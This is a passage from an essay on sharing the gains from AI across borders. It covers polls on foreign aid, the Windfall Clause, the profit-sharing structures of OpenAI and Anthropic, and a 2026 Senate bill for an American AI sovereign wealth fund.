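Most voters say they want to help. Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,001 people in eleven countries for *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*. Among those who took a side, 70 percent favoured giving at least 0.7 percent of rich countries' output in aid. In a 2026 poll that Sahoo and colleagues report, about 74 percent of people in nine OECD countries favoured giving 0.5 percent of output to the governments of poor countries, and 71 percent favoured giving it directly to people in those countries. About 60 percent said they would donate 0.5 percent of their own income if everyone in rich countries did the same and this was enough to end extreme poverty.

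That last question describes a world in which everyone else pays. Nobody faces that choice at present, and saying yes to a pollster costs nothing. Answers also depend on how pollsters ask and count:

- Fabre reports 64 percent acceptance of an income tax on the richest 3 percent of the world's people to reduce poverty. This leaves out people who were indifferent. Of everyone who answered, 50 percent were in favour and 28 percent against.
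- When Americans learned that a global climate scheme with equal payments to everyone would cost the average American 90 dollars a month, 49 percent accepted it. A levy that would raise air fares by 30 percent was the least popular of ten global policies.
- In an earlier survey, people choosing between poor countries and health and education at home gave the poor countries a third of the revenue from a wealth tax. When Fabre offered four domestic options instead of one, the share fell to 17.5 percent.

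Support is at least partly sincere. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose an imaginary party's programme when it included a tax on millionaires that partly funds poor countries, and 4 points less likely when it included a cut in aid. But hardly anyone mentioned global inequality when Fabre asked about their concerns and wishes. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, also found that a made-up hostile media campaign reduced support for the climate scheme by 11 points. Politicians can therefore cut aid without losing many votes, even though most voters would prefer them not to.

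A majority of Fabre's respondents agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought rich countries had a historical responsibility to help. So the public seems closer to Singer than Pogge. People may be willing to pay for a floor without accepting that they have harmed anyone or that the poor are entitled to a share of their wealth.

### When the rich do not pay

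Rich countries could still have a duty to pay even though they have failed to, just as people still owe tax where evasion is widespread. They can afford a scheme costing half a percent of OECD output, and the surveys make it harder for governments to say that voters would never allow it. The remaining doubts are about whether cash would reach people in war zones and how it would affect prices and currencies. Those doubts might justify starting in peaceful countries and expanding gradually, but not the cuts of 2025.

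The record also weakens the hope that AI will end poverty simply by making help cheap, because help is already cheap. If world output doubled and the scheme's cost stayed the same, that cost would fall from 0.28 to 0.14 percent of output, but a government that does not pay the larger share may not pay the smaller one either. Extreme gains could make even very stingy donors useful. If the donor countries' income grew tenfold and they gave only 0.05 percent of it, they would still give about 335 billion dollars a year, more than the scheme costs now. But this depends on the share not falling any further and on most of the money going to the poorest people, which is not how donors spend it today.

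If governments fail to meet their duty, Waldron's next wave of duties may fall on rich individuals and companies, which reopens the dispute about fair shares. But the governments' own duty remains. If a founder pays for a clinic that a government has abandoned, the government still owes the money, and other donors may learn that they can stop paying too. Besides donating, citizens can vote or campaign to restore aid. Reversing a tenth of the 2025 cuts would be worth about 4 billion dollars a year.

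The 0.7 percent target gives reason to doubt that voluntary promises are reliable. Countries agreed only to make their best efforts to meet it, the deadline passed in the 1970s, and countries that miss it face no penalty. The four countries that met it in 2025 show that such a promise can work where voters and parties keep supporting it. Elsewhere, new governments dropped or ignored their predecessors' commitments. A company that promises to share future AI profits could do the same under new managers, unless someone has the power to enforce the promise.

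## The Windfall Clause and sharing AI profits across borders

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out the first detailed scheme for sharing AI profits. A company that adopted the clause would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world output. Because a court could enforce the contract, the company would find it harder to drop its promise. The scheme came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and OpenAI was among its funders.

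The donation depends on the company's profit for the year before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration:

| Part of the year's profit, as a percentage of world output | Share the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| From 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| From 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. "The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns 5 trillion dollars in profit in 2060, when world output may be 268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first 268 billion, 1 percent of the next 2,412 billion (24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining 2,320 billion (464 billion). The total is 488 billion dollars, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

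When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under these rates. NVIDIA would now owe something too. If it earned 260 billion dollars a year and world output were 110 trillion, it would have to donate about 1.5 billion.

These rates raise the most money if a single company earns nearly all the profits. Ten companies that each earned 0.9 percent of world output would together donate only 0.08 percent of it. One company that earned the full 9 percent would donate 1.6 percent, twenty times as much. The cash transfers that Sahoo and colleagues costed would take 0.28 percent of world output, and a single signatory would cover that only once its profits reached about 2.4 percent.

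### Why promise so early

A company that signs early expects to pay very little, because it will probably never earn enough to owe 488 billion dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning 5 trillion dollars a year from 2060 onwards. They discount future payments at 10 percent a year, roughly what investors in software companies expect to earn. At that rate, the whole stream of donations was worth 65 billion dollars in 2019, and a 1 percent chance of owing it cost about 650 million. The more usual discounting formula puts the cost at 1.1 billion, which is still a small sum for a large company. Gilead, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave over 400 million that year.

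Signing the clause costs a company more as windfall profits become more likely. If a company thought it had a 20 percent chance of earning such profits, starting in ten years, the same method would put the cost of signing at about 340 billion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called their project time-sensitive. They also point out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon, so the companies most likely to owe money are the least likely to sign.

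An early promise also has a moral advantage, because while nobody knows which company will win, each has some reason to accept terms it would think fair if another company won. This is a little like Rawls's veil of ignorance, although people who will never own AI shares don't take part in the agreement.

Signing early also matters in company law. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest and may make only reasonable donations. Judges there take some guidance from a tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of their taxable income, and a windfall payment could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the decision to sign by its expected cost at the time. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought in over 5 billion dollars before tax. Investors had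 valued the company at 100 million dollars earlier that year, so 5 billion would have been absurd pay, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

In a 2019 talk about the clause, O'Keefe said that American courts had sided with the company in all seven cases in which shareholders challenged corporate donations. Those donations were all far smaller than a windfall payment would be. Directors can also rely less on the argument from expected cost if they sign when that cost is already hundreds of billions of dollars.

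Once directors have signed, the contract should be hard for the company to escape. American courts tend to enforce promises to charities, especially if the charity has acted on them, and shareholders would have about three years from the signing to sue. The 1 percent bracket also makes escape harder, because a company that has paid small sums for years can hardly claim it never meant to be bound.

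### Whether the promise creates the claim

O'Keefe and colleagues give several moral reasons for sharing, which support different kinds of duty. One is beneficence, since a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Another is harm, since AI may leave people unemployable through no fault of their own and everyone bears the risks of its development, so some people may have a complaint. A third is contribution, since the public has paid for basic research and engineers' education. Yet in explaining why a company might prefer the clause to a tax, they call signing it "supererogatory", meaning good but not required.

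If signing the Windfall Clause goes beyond what duty requires, nobody is entitled to anything until a company signs. But if the public is owed a return on what it paid for, signing only acknowledges an existing debt, and a company that refuses to sign owes just as much. The Norwegian translator whose website was used to train a model has a claim whether or not the company has heard of the clause.

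The particular rates do seem to come from the promise alone. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 1 percent because large companies already give away about that much, and 20 percent because it is close to an ordinary corporate tax rate. They wanted companies to stay competitive and be willing to join. Nobody could work out these rates from what the translator contributed, what a call-centre worker lost or what the farmer in Mozambique needs.

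A promise can still help someone who already has a claim. O'Neill objected that the farmer cannot claim aid until somebody has the duty to provide it, and the clause addresses this by specifying a company and an amount. The promise could also create new claims among people who relied on it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages. If engineers accept lower pay because their employer has promised to share a windfall, they have partly paid for the promise and can complain if the company breaks it.

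The company's profits determine when it must pay, but the duty exists because the company promised to pay or already owed something for a reason other than its affluence.

### Who would hold the money

The company would contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the donations and passes them on. Whether the farmer could demand anything therefore depends on how the distributor works.

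O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a fund in which experts make grants to whatever improves human welfare most. The farmer might well benefit, but he would have no right to it. They also sketch a "Windfall Trust", which would make every living person an equal beneficiary with the legal right to hold the trustees to account. The farmer would then have a claim, and so would the shareholder in California. Divided among 8 billion people, 488 billion dollars a year comes to 61 dollars each. Divided among the 811 million people in extreme poverty, it comes to about 600 dollars each. The trust would give everyone a claim, but the experts' fund could do far more for the people who need the money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, has taken up the trust idea in a project of the same name.

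Any such distributor would be an obvious target for corrupt officials and greedy governments. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest recruiting managers from several countries, requiring more than one of them to approve each grant, and giving outsiders a contractual right to sue. That right matters because in the United States usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money.

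Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that elected governments have more legitimacy than a private fund, and they would let a fair global tax replace the clause. But a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, and the companies most likely to earn a windfall are in rich countries. The 2025 cuts in foreign aid suggest that those countries would share little of the money with poorer ones.

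Distributing profits also leaves the company in control of its AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ways of not paying

A company might try to avoid its obligation by moving profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should cover the whole corporate group. The company might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed the clause. But the sale price would count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would lose money unless the buyer paid at least what the AI was worth to the seller before subtracting any donations.

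A company that grows very valuable without making a profit is harder to deal with. Anthropic was still losing money on its operations when it listed at 1.5 trillion dollars. As long as a developer spends everything it earns on chips and research, its owners can become extremely rich through the share price while the clause requires no donations. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the donations on the company's market value, but this could force a company to pay when it had no profits. Donating shares avoids both problems, because the recipient gains whenever the other owners do.

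A successful signatory would also be one of the world's most powerful organisations. It could hire the best lawyers, pay for friendly politicians and perhaps use AI that no court or regulator could match. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing a country with strong courts, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These measures might work against a company that still felt bound by the law. O'Keefe said in the talk that he did not expect the project to solve the wider problem of keeping such a company under the law.

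### Why a company would sign

A company might sign the Windfall Clause to attract idealistic researchers, please its customers or make governments less eager to seize its profits. But investors would probably prefer a rival that had made no such promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest issuing new shares whose holders would be paid from windfall profits before the recipients of the donations. This would reduce new investors' losses but might leave less money to donate.

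Competition can also give companies a reason to sign the clause together. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that will earn the winner 1,000 billion dollars (the numbers here are invented). If both are equally careful, each has an even chance of winning. A company that skips safety tests raises its chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 billion on average, but it also risks a disaster that costs it 95 billion on average. Both therefore skip the tests, neither gets ahead, and each can expect 405 billion. If both have promised to give away 6 percent of the prize, skipping the tests gains a company only 94 billion, so neither does it. Each can then expect to keep 470 billion, 65 billion more than if neither had signed.

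A company that signed alone would be worse off, because it would run the tests while its rival skipped them, and could expect only 376 billion. This suggests the clause should take effect only when the main competitors have signed. The result depends heavily on the numbers, though, since a small promise changes nothing if skipping tests gives a company a large lead.

### Lower prices instead of donations

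To donate enormous profits, a company must first charge its customers enormous sums. Schnidman and Korinek find in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* that a developer can create more social welfare by lowering its prices than by extracting large profits. One reason is that high prices exclude people who would be willing to pay what the service costs to provide.

Suppose an AI tutor costs 1 dollar a month per user to provide. A billion people would pay up to 20 dollars for it, and another billion, who are poorer, would pay up to 3. At a price of 20 dollars, the company makes a profit of 19 billion dollars a month and the poorer billion go without. At 1 dollar, the company makes no profit, but the richer users gain 19 dollars each and the poorer users gain 2, for a total of 21 billion. The low price creates more benefit, but about nine tenths of it goes to the richer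 users. If the company charged 20 dollars and gave its profit to the poorer billion, they would get 19 dollars each instead of 2.

So whether lower prices are better for the poor depends on how far we can trust the company to donate its profits and the distributor to spend them well. Schnidman and Korinek also recommend charging less in poor countries, which would avoid much of the conflict. In the example, the company could charge richer users 20 dollars and poorer users 1 dollar, and still have 19 billion to donate. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that a 20-dollar monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. They knew of no leading developer that charged richer countries more to subsidise poorer ones.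 One difficulty is that customers in rich countries can get the lower price by using software that makes their computers appear to be in poor ones.

A price cut also gives nobody a claim, because the company can raise the price again next year.

### What companies have promised

When Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to pass on profits above a threshold. It had capped investors' returns in 2019, limiting the first investors to a hundred times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the cap.

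OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company in ordinary shares. Replacing the old caps on investors' returns with this stake made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if its gains are extreme, which is the situation the Windfall Clause addresses. Suppose the caps had let investors keep $1 trillion. If OpenAI returned $1 trillion to its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would get $260 billion from its stake. If OpenAI returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would get only $1.3 trillion from its stake.

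The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This could make up some of the difference, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi argues that the restructuring took an enormous amount from the nonprofit. OpenAI says it needed the new structure to raise capital, and that the foundation stands to gain more from OpenAI's success in the long run than any other single owner.

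If the restructuring did take something OpenAI had promised to humanity, it is unclear who could demand it back. OpenAI negotiated the change for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued for up to 150 billion dollars, accusing the company of breaching a charitable trust. According to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), the jury found he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether he was right. The farmer in Mozambique had no part in either process, though OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity."

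The OpenAI Foundation is very rich on paper but has spent little so far. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, puts its holdings at 167 billion dollars at the end of 2025 and its grants that year at about 41 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it planned to give at least 1 billion in 2026, or 0.6 percent of those holdings. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) commits the first 25 billion to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. Medical research may eventually help the world's poorest people a great deal, but it would not give them a claim to part of the fund.

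Anthropic has set aside 5 percent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* values the fund at about $80 billion and reports that its first commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers. The fund's stake may rise by 2 percentage points each time the company's value increases by more than half. If the company's value rose by just over half and the stake went from 5 to 7 percent, the fund would be worth about twice as much. This is the closest any leading developer now comes to a Windfall Clause, because the value of the public's stake would grow faster than the value of the company. Anthropic has also said it would consider paying some groups of people directly.

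The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares is much looser. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which draws on a report in Fortune, says the company's share prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They can give away up to 98 percent of their shares and still help control just over half of the votes.

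Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. That sounds like a duty, perhaps even one to repair harm. But a pledge that can be revoked at any time gives nobody a claim to the money. The fund's 5 percent is different if the founders no longer control the shares, but the public's claims on it will depend on the fund's rules and who may enforce them.

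### Sharing between countries

Governments can also share the benefits of AI, and not only as money. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI (such as chips, data and skilled engineers), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. Mozambique's government could spend money on mosquito nets, teachers or a subscription to an AI service, whichever it needed most. It would have little use for chips without reliable electricity and people to run them.

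But money would not make Mozambique less dependent on foreign AI, and some governments worry most about that dependence. Other advocates of sharing have strategic motives. Officials in the Trump administration, for example, have supported giving other countries access to American AI to limit rivals' influence. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the American export bank approved nearly 8 million dollars of financing to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. Such financing may be useful to the buyers, but lending customers money to buy a product does not usually fulfill a duty of justice.

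Dennis and colleagues identify five difficulties with all such plans, which affect some kinds of sharing more than others. One is that sharing may be redundant, because AI is already spreading by itself. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, a free model, and prices for paid models have fallen fast. That is a good reason not to spend scarce aid on subsidising chatbots, but it does not affect a claim to part of the profits, since a company with customers in every country can still have owners in only a few.

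Sharing may also be intractable because it requires governments or companies to act against their own interests, and no international court can make them do so. The history of the 0.7 percent aid target shows that this is the main problem with sharing money.

Sharing AI profits as cash adds very little to safety risks, but giving more people access to powerful AI can increase the risk that someone will misuse it, for example to develop a biological weapon. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Helping more companies to compete may also tempt them all to skip safety tests. Poor countries might suffer most from a disaster, because they have fewer resources to respond. A developer could reduce the danger by letting people use a model only through its own servers, though those users would then depend on the developer.

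Governments also have strategic reasons to keep AI to themselves. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most valuable, which is also when a claim to a share would be worth most.

Finally, a powerful country could coerce a poorer one by threatening to stop sharing the benefits of AI if it votes the wrong way at the United Nations. How wrong this would be depends partly on whether the poorer country is owed those benefits. A donor may attach conditions to a gift, within limits, but a government that withholds what it owes in order to win a vote is more like an employer who refuses to pay wages until the staff support his candidate.

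An international fund could make it harder to issue such threats by acting as an intermediary between donors and recipients. In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for AI, to which governments and companies could voluntarily give money, computing power or other help. The fund would support a minimum level of access to AI, rather than of food or income, in countries that lack computing power, data and skills.

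Dennis and colleagues also describe a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally. Its payments would rise with the companies' profits, and it would not need new donations every year. But governments or other donors would first have to pay for the shares, and a meaningful stake in companies worth trillions of dollars would cost hundreds of billions.

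## The 2026 bill for an American AI wealth fund

A tax is compulsory, whereas a company may find a way out of a promise it regrets. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax AI companies by transferring half of each company's shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or large AI models. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic would all have to pay the tax. A company like Google, which also has other businesses, would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

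Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving each existing shareholder's stake. The rule would apply to each class of shares separately, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's value at about 7 trillion dollars. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of that, minus running costs, on payments to Americans and on health care, education, housing and the environment. Sanders expects the first payments to exceed 1,000 dollars per person. The bill gives nobody a right to a payment, because Congress would have to vote for the payments and could spend the year's money entirely on housing instead.

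Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders supply, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and send representatives to each company's board. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and their representatives could put these goals ahead of profit.

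This tax is based on a company's AI sales rather than its affluence, so a developer that loses money would have to hand over half its shares, while an oil company with enormous profits would owe nothing. In *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, Sanders also calls for a 5 percent wealth tax on billionaires, regardless of how they became rich, to pay $3,000 to every member of a working-class family. The AI tax needs a justification specific to AI, which Sanders provides.

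### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June without co-sponsors, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and he plans several AI bills, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

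Trump likes the general idea. In June he said that giving the public pieces of AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). In an interview published in October, he ruled out nationalising the leading developers but said he "might" take stakes in them (Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). His model is Intel, a chipmaker in which the government took a stake of about 10 percent in 2025. He has since talked of a stake in NVIDIA too, though Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that he has not yet raised it with the company.

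Trump's advisers have disagreed about where the shares should go. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that the leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their stock. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value those stakes at about 800 billion dollars. If the government spent 5 percent of that each year, as under the Sanders bill, it would spend 40 billion dollars a year, or a little under 120 dollars for each American. Hill and Menke think both plans are too small for America's needs. They expect Altman's fund to run out, and want a permanent one funded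 by its investment returns. Semafor describes Altman's plan, the smaller of the two, as an extremely tough sell for most of the industry beyond OpenAI.

All these proposals are national. OpenAI's version would give "every citizen" a stake, as quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A national limit is especially awkward for Sanders because his reason for taxing AI companies applies to the whole world.

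### Humanity's knowledge and America's money

In his Senate speech introducing the idea, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders said that AI rests on books, songs, computer code, research and online comments from many generations. He accused the companies of using this work without permission or payment, and concluded that the wealth it produces "must benefit humanity". The bill's opening findings make the same argument, which combines a claim based on inherited knowledge with a claim on behalf of people whose work companies are using now. Both claims also apply to people outside the United States. For example, the bill offers nothing to a Norwegian translator whose website a company copied, although she has the same complaint as an American in her position.

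Five percent of 7 trillion dollars is 350 billion dollars a year. What each person would get depends on who shares it:

| Who shares the 350 billion dollars | Number of people | Each person's share per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | about 340 million | about $1,000 | about $2.80 |
| Everyone alive | about 8.2 billion | about $43 | about 12 cents |
| People in extreme poverty | 811 million | about $430 | about $1.18 |

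Each American would therefore receive nearly as much per day as the World Bank's poverty line of $3. The same money would give each person in extreme poverty $1.18 a day, about two fifths of that line, but hardly any of them start from nothing. The farmer in Mozambique, who lives on $2 a day, would rise just above the line. The money would also buy more than the table suggests, because the poverty line is set in dollars that buy what a dollar buys in the United States. Where prices are half as high, $1.18 buys as much as $2.36 does in Ohio. The cash scheme that Sahoo and colleagues costed allows for imperfect targeting and would need about $500 billion a year for the present line. The fund could pay for about 70 percent of it.

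Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so if everyone has an equal claim to humanity's knowledge, they are entitled to about 4 percent of the payout, or 15 billion dollars. If claims depend on contributions instead, they may be entitled to more, since Americans have probably written an unusually large share, though not all, of the text and code that companies use to train models.

### Oil in Alaska and Norway

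Sanders gives Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and pays its residents a yearly dividend, which was 3,284 dollars in 2022 and 1,000 dollars in 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) explains that people must have lived in the state for at least 12 months to qualify. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, is worth about 2.2 trillion dollars, or nearly 400,000 dollars for each Norwegian. The fund Sanders wants would be worth about 20,000 dollars for each American. Norway uses part of its fund to pay for public services rather than sending citizens cheques, and Reason reports that lawmakers may spend no more than 3 percent a year.

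Both funds exclude outsiders because of where the oil is. Nearly all governments accept that natural resources belong to the state or country where they are found. Under that rule, an Alaskan gets the dividend without having drilled a well, and a Texan has no complaint about being left out. Beitz, Steiner and Pogge would reject the rule, since each would make countries share some of the value of their resources. So the precedents depend on a principle that is disputed even before anyone applies it to AI.

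The principle also applies poorly to knowledge. Sanders calls accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil", but it does not come only from the United States. The translator wrote her pages in Norway, and Leibniz worked out binary arithmetic in Germany. Oil is also used up, so a country that sells it has a reason to save some of the proceeds for later generations, whereas training a model on a book does not use up the book.

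The United States has the data centres, the offices and many of the engineers on its territory, which is a good reason to let it tax the business done there. But a right to tax business is different from owning the resource, and the same reasoning would let other governments tax AI services sold to their own citizens. If location decided who should get the money, Californians would also have a much better claim than the people of Vermont, whom Sanders represents.

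### Reasons for stopping at the border

The fund's supporters could defend the national limit without relying on territory, for example by appealing to shared citizenship. Statists such as Blake and Nagel think people who live under the same state owe one another equality that they don't owe foreigners. If they are right, Congress may have a duty to spread the gains from AI among Americans but no duty to spread them equally across the world.

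But Sanders describes the wealth as partly stolen. Suppose thieves have taken 100 books from a street, four of them from one family, and the police recover them all. Members of the family may have special duties to each other, but these do not entitle them to the other 96 books. Statists can accept this, because denying that we owe foreigners equality does not commit them to denying that we owe foreigners their property. Sanders could drop the accusation of theft and appeal to citizenship alone. Limiting the fund's benefits to Americans would then make sense, but he would need another reason why AI companies should give up half their shares when equally rich companies in other industries give up none.

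Another possible reason is that Congress can tax only companies within its reach and cannot set up a world fund by itself, so perhaps each government should tax its own companies and look after its own people. This division of labour would be sensible if every country had AI companies to tax, but most of the industry is in the United States, so Mozambique would get almost nothing. The power to collect money also doesn't settle who should receive it. A court that seizes a thief's bank account doesn't keep the money just because no one else could seize it, and Congress already spends tax money abroad on foreign aid.

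Supporters might also appeal to democratic consent, since Americans elect the Congress that would pass the tax and can vote out politicians who spend it badly. A fund that sent most of its money abroad might not survive the next election, which is a serious practical problem. But people can consent only to giving up what is theirs. The translator cannot vote in American elections, so American voters can hardly waive her claim for her. Voters also might not insist on keeping everything. The people Fabre surveyed gave poor countries 17.5 percent of the revenue from a wealth tax. The same share of the AI fund's payout would be about 61 billion dollars a year, roughly a third of all official aid in 2025.

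Finally, Americans have helped fund AI and bear some of its risks. American investors put up much of the money, taxpayers supported decades of research, and many workers may lose their jobs. I think this is the best of the four reasons, because it may entitle Americans to more than their 4 percent, but it does not justify giving them everything. The investors' risk is a reason to reward investors, yet the bill would take half of their shares, including those of foreign investors. Workers outside the United States may lose their jobs too, and the call-centre staff in the Philippines have much less to fall back on. If AI endangers everyone's life, as Bostrom and colleagues fear, Americans are a small share of the people at risk.

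These reasons could justify a fund that gives Americans much more than people elsewhere, particularly if we combine the last one with citizenship. None of them justifies giving people in other countries nothing while claiming that AI belongs to humanity. The bill could easily avoid this contradiction by reserving part of the payout for poorer countries, though whether to reserve a tenth or a third would still be a political decision. Reserving a tenth would cost each American about 100 dollars a year and provide 35 billion dollars, or 43 dollars for each person in extreme poverty.

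### Whether the fund could pay

Owning shares does not by itself provide cash, so it is unclear where the fund would find 350 billion dollars a year. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Semafor that he expects AI companies to pay no normal dividends for a very long time. They are more likely to spend the money on chips and research. Even if NVIDIA paid out all of its profit, about 260 billion dollars a year at its latest rate, the fund's half would be only 130 billion.

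Under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell shares, but the bill does not specify another source of cash. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year, it would have sold half of them after about 14 years, and the public's stake in each company would have fallen from half to a quarter. The smaller stake might not matter if the companies kept growing, because share prices rising by more than 5 percent a year would offset the sales. But large yearly sales could push prices down.

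Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing if the value of AI companies collapsed. He is right that the government would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But people could still lose income. If AI shares fell by half, the yearly payment would soon fall from about 1,000 dollars to 500, and a family that had come to rely on it for rent would be in trouble. Congress could also rescue a company with other money, and it might be more tempted to if every voter were a part-owner.

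### Whether investors would leave

A tax levied only once would do little harm to later investment if investors believed it would not be repeated. Sanders calls his tax one-time, but the U.S. Senate text also applies it to every share a company issues afterwards, including shares given to staff. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first tax, the fund owns half of it, and the company wants to raise $10 billion by selling new shares. It must give the fund one free share for each share it sells.

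If new investors put in 10 billion dollars and the company's value rises by the same amount, their shares are worth 10 billion and the fund's half grows from 50 billion to 55 billion. The original private owners' part falls from 50 billion to 45 billion. They break even only if the investment adds 20 billion to the company's value, so they would turn down many investments that are worth making. Companies could avoid the problem by borrowing or by investing their own profits, but a young developer that is losing money has no profits to invest and often cannot borrow enough. It would also have a strong reason to keep its AI sales below 200 million dollars, because reaching that threshold would mean giving the fund half the company.

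Analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. To prevent this, the bill would keep taxing a company that moves its headquarters overseas if its old shareholders still own most of it, or if its managers and much of its business stay in the United States. This would block the simplest ways to avoid the tax, but engineers could still start their next company in another country.

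Sanders may not mind slower investment much, since he says the American people must be able to "slow it down" and wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. But a much slower industry would be worth less, so he cannot also count on a $7 trillion fund.

### The government as part-owner

Reason warns that politicians have misused state funds elsewhere. Russia, for example, has spent its fund on the war in Ukraine. Even Norway, which runs its fund far better, struggles to keep politics out of arguments about which companies are ethical enough to own. The bill offers some protection against this. Commissioners may not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after they leave. The president may remove them only for serious failings, and they must publish their votes every quarter.

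American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' behaviour, but if every representative voted to delay a product to protect workers, it would be hard to tell whether they had been coordinated or had simply agreed. Common ownership might sometimes be welcome, since an owner with a duty to protect the public could stop competing companies from skipping safety tests, but the same owner could also let them all charge higher prices.

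Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake in AI companies also gives the government a financial reason to help them grow. These companies earn part of their revenue abroad, so American voters would gain when a hospital in Peru paid more for its software, and would lose when another country taxed AI services to support its own unemployed. A fund that pays only Americans might therefore make their government less willing to share the gains with people in other countries.

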